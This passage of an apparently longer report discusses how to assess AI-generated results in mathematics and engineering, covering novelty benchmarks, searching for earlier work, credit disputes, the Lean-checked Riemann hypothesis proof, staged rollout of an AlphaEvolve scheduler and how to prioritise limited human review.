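Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, also score features, but against a fixed standard. Ten models described creatures from other planets, and three other models judged whether each of ten features differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. A creature that rolls counts as a departure, but one with six legs is typical because it still walks. The ten models' average scores ranged from 3.28 to 6.55 out of 10. With the plainest prompt, every model scored higher than a group of 100 people, who averaged 1.93.

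This doesn't show that models are more imaginative. A feature that a description leaves out scores zero, so longer descriptions tend to score higher, and the people were paid volunteers who typically spent 11 minutes on the task. A model may also have taken its creature from a science fiction novel. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that their score, which measures how far an output is from the ordinary, can't distinguish a remembered creature from a newly imagined one.

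A model can also judge novelty directly. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,684 papers from a language-processing conference. Models read what each paper's introduction presented as new and wrote an assessment, which the researchers compared with the human reviewers' comments. No model covered more than about 27% of the reviewers' points about novelty. GPT-4o criticised less often than the reviewers did, while a model trained on peer reviews criticised more often and sometimes invented faults.

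Agreement with reviewers is an imperfect standard, because reviewers miss earlier work too. The larger problem is that an introduction gives the authors' view of what is new, so a judge who reads nothing else can tell whether the claim sounds convincing, but not whether someone has already published the same thing. Most of the models did not cover more of the reviewers' points when given additional retrieved material.

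### Novel solutions that did not win

Solutions can also score high on novelty without being good. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran agents on ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where people had published between 877 and 3,747 solutions to each. For each agent solution, a program used embedding distance to find the most similar human solutions. GPT-5 then rated how different the agent's approach was from those, on a scale of 0 to 4.

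| Source of the solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| People, gold medal level | 0.74 |
| People, silver medal level | 0.52 |
| People, bronze medal level | 0.29 |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 17 of its 80 runs did well enough for any medal. Its results improved steadily over a run, but changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost uncorrelated with changes in the result. In one run, on recognising diseases in cassava leaves, it reached a highly unusual approach by its fourth attempt, then refined it over six more attempts without improving its result.

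Bhushan and colleagues also measured the novelty of solutions to the wrong competition, such as an image program entered in a text contest. These averaged 2.39, while GPT-5's solutions to the right competition averaged 1.42. The researchers included this test to show that GPT-5's solutions were at least relevant to the task, but it also shows that novelty scores alone are a poor basis for choosing solutions, since irrelevant ones can score higher.

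The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The medal-level solutions were written after each competition ended, when people could study what had worked for others, so they naturally resemble earlier ones. GPT-5 is also an old model now, and a stronger one might turn more of its unusual approaches into good results. Among the people, novelty and success went together, so they don't have to conflict.

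### How to search for earlier work

No score can replace a search for the earlier result. A failed search makes an earlier result less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose 40% of apparently new solutions of some kind have an earlier match, and a search finds an existing match 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a match falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.6), or 17%. A second, equally good search that is independent of the first lowers it to 6%. If the second search misses everything the first one missed, the chance remains 17%. The assessor should therefore vary the searches as much as possible.

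One way to check whether a solution is new is to restate it in the language of other fields. Erdős problem 707 is about sets of whole numbers, but Marshall Hall published a counterexample in a 1947 paper on finite geometry, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Someone who searched only for Erdős's terms would not have found it. A model can quickly suggest what a statistician, physicist or engineer would call the same object. Specific numbers are also good search terms, because a constant such as 2.2202 is the same in every field.

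The assessor should search for the key lemma as well as the theorem. An earlier author may have proved the lemma for another purpose without deriving the theorem, or may have proved something more general. If the lemma is already published and the theorem follows from it in a few lines, the solution is a new application of a known result, and the write-up should describe it that way.

Models are very good at this kind of search, as Sawhney and Sellke found. It is best to use a separate model, or at least a fresh conversation, and to tell the model that an earlier solution exists and ask it to find that solution. Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts much the same instruction, and those experts found sources that others had missed. The model should give the exact theorem and page, and a person should check them in the paper, because models sometimes cite real papers for results that aren't in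 them.

Some results are not online. After a model solved Erdős problem 281, people traced the main ingredient of the solution to an obscure theorem printed in full only in a 1966 book. In such cases the best source is a specialist who remembers the older literature. It helps to ask specialists whether they have seen a particular lemma or construction before, which they can often answer in a minute, rather than whether a long manuscript is new. When Feng and colleagues showed their solutions to outside experts, the number considered new fell again.

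Finally, whoever publishes the solution should present its novelty as provisional. They can write "we found no earlier proof as of 5 December" instead of "the first proof", because the former remains true even if someone later finds an earlier one. A useful announcement also states the terms and databases searched, the people consulted, the date the model's training text ends, and whether the model had web access, so that readers know where to look next.

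### Who gets the credit

A person who proves an already published theorem can usually say that they had never read the earlier paper. In her remarks on the unit distance proof, Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that this excuse is weaker for a model, because it has in some sense read the work it fails to cite. But nobody can show that the model used that work. The practical solution is to give credit wherever the resemblance is close, even without evidence of copying. For example, Pomerance deserves a mention in the solution to problem 728 whether or not his papers influenced the model.

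That duty falls on the people who publish the result. Feng and colleagues argue that mathematical papers should always be written by people, even when the AI's mathematics is entirely correct, because only a person can take responsibility for their accuracy and attributions.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations concerns concurrent work. Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained a related result for the frictionless Euler equations under a smooth external force. OpenAI released its proof for the Navier–Stokes equations around the same time, and OpenAI's agents had also started from a result about the Euler equations.

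Buckmaster and Alpöge have a claim to some of the credit because OpenAI began its search after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Such a rumour is valuable even if it contains no mathematics, because it gives a company reason to spend millions of dollars on computing for a problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa have a separate claim because the proof builds on their published method of combining layers of flow.

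In OpenAI's favour, a rumour does not provide a proof, and the company says its agents found their own argument for the Euler equations. Friction tends to smooth out a flow, so a singularity in a flow without friction does not automatically imply one in a flow with friction. OpenAI also published a complete manuscript and a Lean proof of a statement that the Clay Institute had set as a prize problem, whereas the Euler result does not solve a prize problem.

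Jiang and colleagues note that the two announcements concern different theorems and that their dates alone can't settle who deserves credit. The facts published so far support dividing the credit: Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the method of layers, Buckmaster and Alpöge as well as OpenAI for the Euler result, and OpenAI for the step to Navier–Stokes. The published facts don't show how much the rumours mattered. On 11 September the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled and said it would deliberately take its time over evaluating the solution and assigning credit.

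## How far to rely on a result that few people understand

Different uses of a result need different evidence, so a result that has passed its checks can be ready for one use long before it is ready for others. For example, a mathematician may use a theorem as a step in another proof, an engineer may put a program into service, and a student may read an argument to learn a method.

### Facts, components and explanations

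To use a theorem as a fact, a person needs to know exactly what it states and that it is true, but not why it is true. For example, Gary Miller devised a test in 1976 that always correctly determines whether a number is prime if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Anyone who runs the test relies on the hypothesis, but the calculation would not use a proof of it. A formal proof is enough for this kind of use if it proves the right statement and outsiders have rerun the check.

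A component has to work in actual use, but a proof covers only what its statement describes. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) cites an argument Fetzer made in 1988: formal verification can relate formal objects to each other, but it can't establish that a formal object matches the thing it represents. A proof that a car's braking program meets its specification doesn't show that the wheel sensor behaves as the specification assumes, so the engineer also needs tests under real conditions and a plan for failure.

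The evidence for an explanation is a person who understands it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) suggests a test for companies that announce AI proofs. The company should pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions. If someone in the audience then used the method on another problem, that would be even better evidence.

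### How much insight a proof took

A proof that an expert could reconstruct from a few simple hints should be quicker to explain than one full of new ideas. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues on the unit distance proof, Timothy Gowers describes a way to measure this, which came out of discussions in his research group at Cambridge. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Gowers's version is the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof.

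He measures the length in bits, by imagining a book that translates strings of zeros and ones into hints and gives the most useful hints the shortest codes. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2^k strings of that length. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to roughly

2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once they have the hint.

Suppose it takes an hour to try one string. A 3-bit hint that leaves 1,000 hours of work takes 8 + 1,000 = 1,008 hours in total. A 9-bit hint that leaves 100 hours takes 512 + 100 = 612, and a 12-bit hint that leaves 5 hours takes 4,096 + 5 = 4,101. The 9-bit hint gives the lowest total, because a longer hint would save work afterwards but take too long to find by trial and error.

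For the unit distance problem, Gowers's list begins with "Look for a counterexample". The book might encode this as a single bit, with the other value meaning "look for a proof", but the hint carried more information than that because most specialists believed the conjecture. If an expert gave a counterexample a 5% chance, for instance, learning that one exists would provide −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits.

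The next step is to generalise Erdős's grid, and its code would be short because generalising is such a common move. Gowers thought this would take an expert quite far, since the grid points already correspond to the Gaussian integers and other number fields have similar integers. Will Sawin suggested a third hint, which was to try a sequence of fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He thought it would help a great deal but would probably not make the rest routine.

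Gowers concluded that the whole list would be fairly short, because an expert could look up many of the ideas. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to the related problem of distinct distances would have needed a much longer list. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be redundant. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding one by trying many things.

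Gowers admits that he is "speculating wildly", and the measure has several weaknesses. The simple formula leaves out the time spent exploring the possible hints, and an expert's motivation also affects how long the work takes. The answer depends on the expert, since a specialist in point sets would need more hints about number fields than Sawin would. People also write the hints after seeing the proof, when the right path looks more obvious.

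Nobody has built the book of hints, so the numbers can't be calculated yet. Researchers could at least set an upper limit by giving hints one at a time to experts who haven't seen a proof and recording how many they need to complete it. The measure would describe only how hard the proof was to find, and a theorem whose proof needs few hints can be just as useful as one whose proof needs many.

### The dispute about unread proofs

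In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, so a solution was a good sign of progress. If a company can get solutions without anyone learning a method, the number of solved problems no longer measures progress in understanding.

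DeMillo and Lipton go further. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and using its proof. In their view, an unreadable proof "fails to function as a proof at all", and a successful Lean check conveys only one bit of information. They also argue that companies can now produce manuscripts at almost no cost, while people have limited time to read them. A release of 722 manuscripts therefore forces mathematicians either to ignore most of them or to give up their own work.

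People have limited attention for checking proofs. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, wrote that checking went smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been longer.

Their technical arguments are weaker. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which a false lemma in a shared library lets anyone prove any statement and makes every result that depends on it unreliable.

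This could happen, but a formal library is in some ways easier to repair than the journal literature. Every lemma comes with its proof, so after fixing a bug in the kernel, people can recheck the whole library and see which proofs now fail. Errors in ordinary papers can go unnoticed for years. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong, long after publication. He concluded that no one checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. In a formal library, a wrong definition is a greater danger than a kernel bug, because the proofs that use it stay valid, so rechecking them doesn't expose the mistake.

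In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have always used results they don't fully understand. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb. He likewise sees building on formally verified machine proofs as expanding the mathematical toolkit. In a separate reply, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what those institutions reward.

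Benjamin Friedman takes a position between the two in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Few mathematicians could meet this standard for every theorem they cite. Lean is also an unusual authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its check.

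Much of the disagreement comes from having different uses for the result in mind. A checked theorem can serve as a fact, as Nguyen says, but the medallists are right that a fact alone doesn't teach anyone a method. It is still disputed whether a large number of solutions makes people less likely to develop methods themselves.

Work on a problem can be valuable even if it fails. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes how much he learned when he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He took differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences, and so on. For the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the first differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the second are 12, 18 and 24, and the third are all 6. For nth powers, the process always ends in the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. According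 to a comment in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, some of what professional mathematicians learn while working out a proof goes into how they present it, for example in the order of the steps or the choice of notation, and a correct machine proof may lack this.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a clear example of a result that people accepted before they understood it. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. Maier adds that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Because so few of these claims are right, assessing a new one requires a checker that almost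 never accepts a wrong proof.

Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as Lean code with a four-page note. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, so he could hardly have passed DeMillo and Lipton's test that day.

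Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities stated the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They could move this fast partly because experts had written and examined the formal statement years earlier. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, describes one problem they had found. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there. If that value had been zero, an early version of the statement would have been false for a trivial reason. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

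Anyone using the result still has to check which statement others have confirmed. The communities compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Miller's test for primes needs the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Alpöge's code also includes a proof of the generalised version, but anyone who relies on it should check that someone has examined that statement just as carefully.

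Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof than to confirm it. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expected the proof to hold up but thought it would take years to extract the ideas. By 25 November, a rewrite had reduced the code from about 17.4 million lines to 112,827. A 265-page guide for human readers reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". Three days after the communities confirmed the proof, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a version that people can read.

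A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Even so, readers using AI models reported apparent problems to Vakil within about eight hours.

### What people do with model proofs

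Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a case in which many people worked on a model's proofs after publication. The critics' case would be much stronger if this never happened. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be numbers very close to 1 at which certain L-functions equal zero, and their existence would have major consequences for the primes. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. They had also shown that the zeros' existence would imply other important results, including that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Andrew Granville called all of this "moot now". Number theorists can give up on proofs that assume the zeros exist as soon as they trust the new theorem, whether or not they have read its proof.

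Within weeks, mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green worked out an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's model Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto then used models to reduce the argument to three pages. He said the proof became shorter because he had been trying to use more elementary methods. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

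This supports the view that people come to understand what machines prove. But Landau–Siegel zeros are famous, and most of the 722 manuscripts are unlikely to attract several teams. Models also did part of the simplifying, so a shorter proof does not by itself show that more people understand it. Kerr's method is better evidence of understanding because he has to reconstruct the details.

Understanding a proof also helps people see where its method fails. After studying the unit distance proof, Sawin considered applying its method to the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. In the original proof, each suitable prime factor can double the number of steps of length 1. In the natural approach to distinct distances, a prime factor of size N reduces the number of distances only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, or about 1% if N is 101. That is too little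 to make up for what is lost by using a field of high degree. A mathematician who knew only that the unit distance conjecture was false could not have foreseen this obstacle.

Thomas Bloom concluded, with some reservations, that the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. It showed that number theory has more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected. But it introduced no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

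### Putting an unexplained solution into service

Engineers often use things that work for reasons they can't fully explain. Novikov and colleagues describe an example from Google, which assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres using a short function written by AlphaEvolve. The function scores how well a job fits a machine. A machine that runs out of memory can't use its spare processor capacity, and vice versa. The researchers tested the function on a simulator with recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search. Google then introduced it across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator.

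The researchers preferred this function to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code. But engineers can read a formula without understanding why it packs jobs better than other formulas. Without that understanding, it is hard to predict when a solution will stop working. For example, if customers start running jobs that need far more memory, nobody can tell from the old results whether the function will still do well.

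A staged release limits the harm from faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose a company has 100,000 machines and first tries a new scheduler on 1,000 of them for a week. If no fault occurs in those 168,000 machine-hours, the company can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3 in 168,000, or one in 56,000 machine-hours. On all 100,000 machines, that could still mean almost two faults an hour. The company should therefore increase the number of machines in steps, perhaps to 10,000 and then to 100,000, and treat each step as a further test.

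The company has to keep monitoring after the last step because conditions change. It should measure more than the score that the search improved, since a scheduler could reduce stranded memory while making urgent jobs wait longer. It can also keep estimating how the old scheduler would have handled the same jobs. If the new one does worse for a full day, the software should switch back automatically.

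Switching back works only if the company has kept the old version ready and the damage is reversible. A data centre can change its scheduler in minutes, but nobody can restore deleted records without a copy or alter a chip after manufacture. When a change can't be undone, most of the evidence has to come before the release. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips, and the chip's designers first confirmed that the circuit would still work correctly. Engineers can often prove that the old and new circuits give the same output for every input, and then they don't need to know how the model found the change.

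### When there are too few reviewers

Each of these precautions takes people's time, and models can produce candidates faster than people can examine them. In software security, the gap can be large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

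Maintainers didn't necessarily ignore the rest. Some reports may have been too recent, and some repairs may not have reached the ledger yet. But a maintainer has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. At four hours per flaw, the 4,866 flaws would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Finding another thousand flaws would do little for security until someone had time to repair them. Models can write repairs too, but someone has to review them.

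The same limit applies to surprising proofs, materials and designs, so someone has to choose which to review. The choice should depend on how likely each is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, how likely a review is to catch it, and how long the review would take.

Suppose a model proposes a change to a firm's payment system that would save $15,000 in its first year. The change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost $500,000. A review takes 40 hours, costs $4,000 and catches such a fault 80% of the time. The firm can repair a fault caught in review at little cost.

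| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss from a fault | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the change | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Adopt it without review | $15,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Review it, then adopt it | $15,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |

Reviewing the change to the payment system is the best choice if the reviewer has nothing more useful to do. But suppose 20 smaller changes also have to go live this week. Each has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $10,000, and a two-hour review would catch the fault 90% of the time. Each review therefore prevents an average loss of $900, so reviewing all 20 changes takes 40 hours and prevents an average of $18,000 in losses. Spending those 40 hours on the payment system would prevent only $8,000.

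The reviewer should therefore start with the small changes, even though a fault in the payment system would cost 50 times as much. The firm should wait for the payment change to be reviewed before adopting it. Waiting a week loses about $290 of the expected saving, but the review is worth $4,000 after its cost.

These figures are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. A firm with no record of similar changes might guess 2% when the true chance is 10%, and adopting the payment change without review would then lose $35,000 on average. Averages are also a poor guide when a single error could ruin the firm or injure someone. The firm should not adopt such changes without review, however small the estimated risk, and if no reviewer is available, it should keep what it already has.
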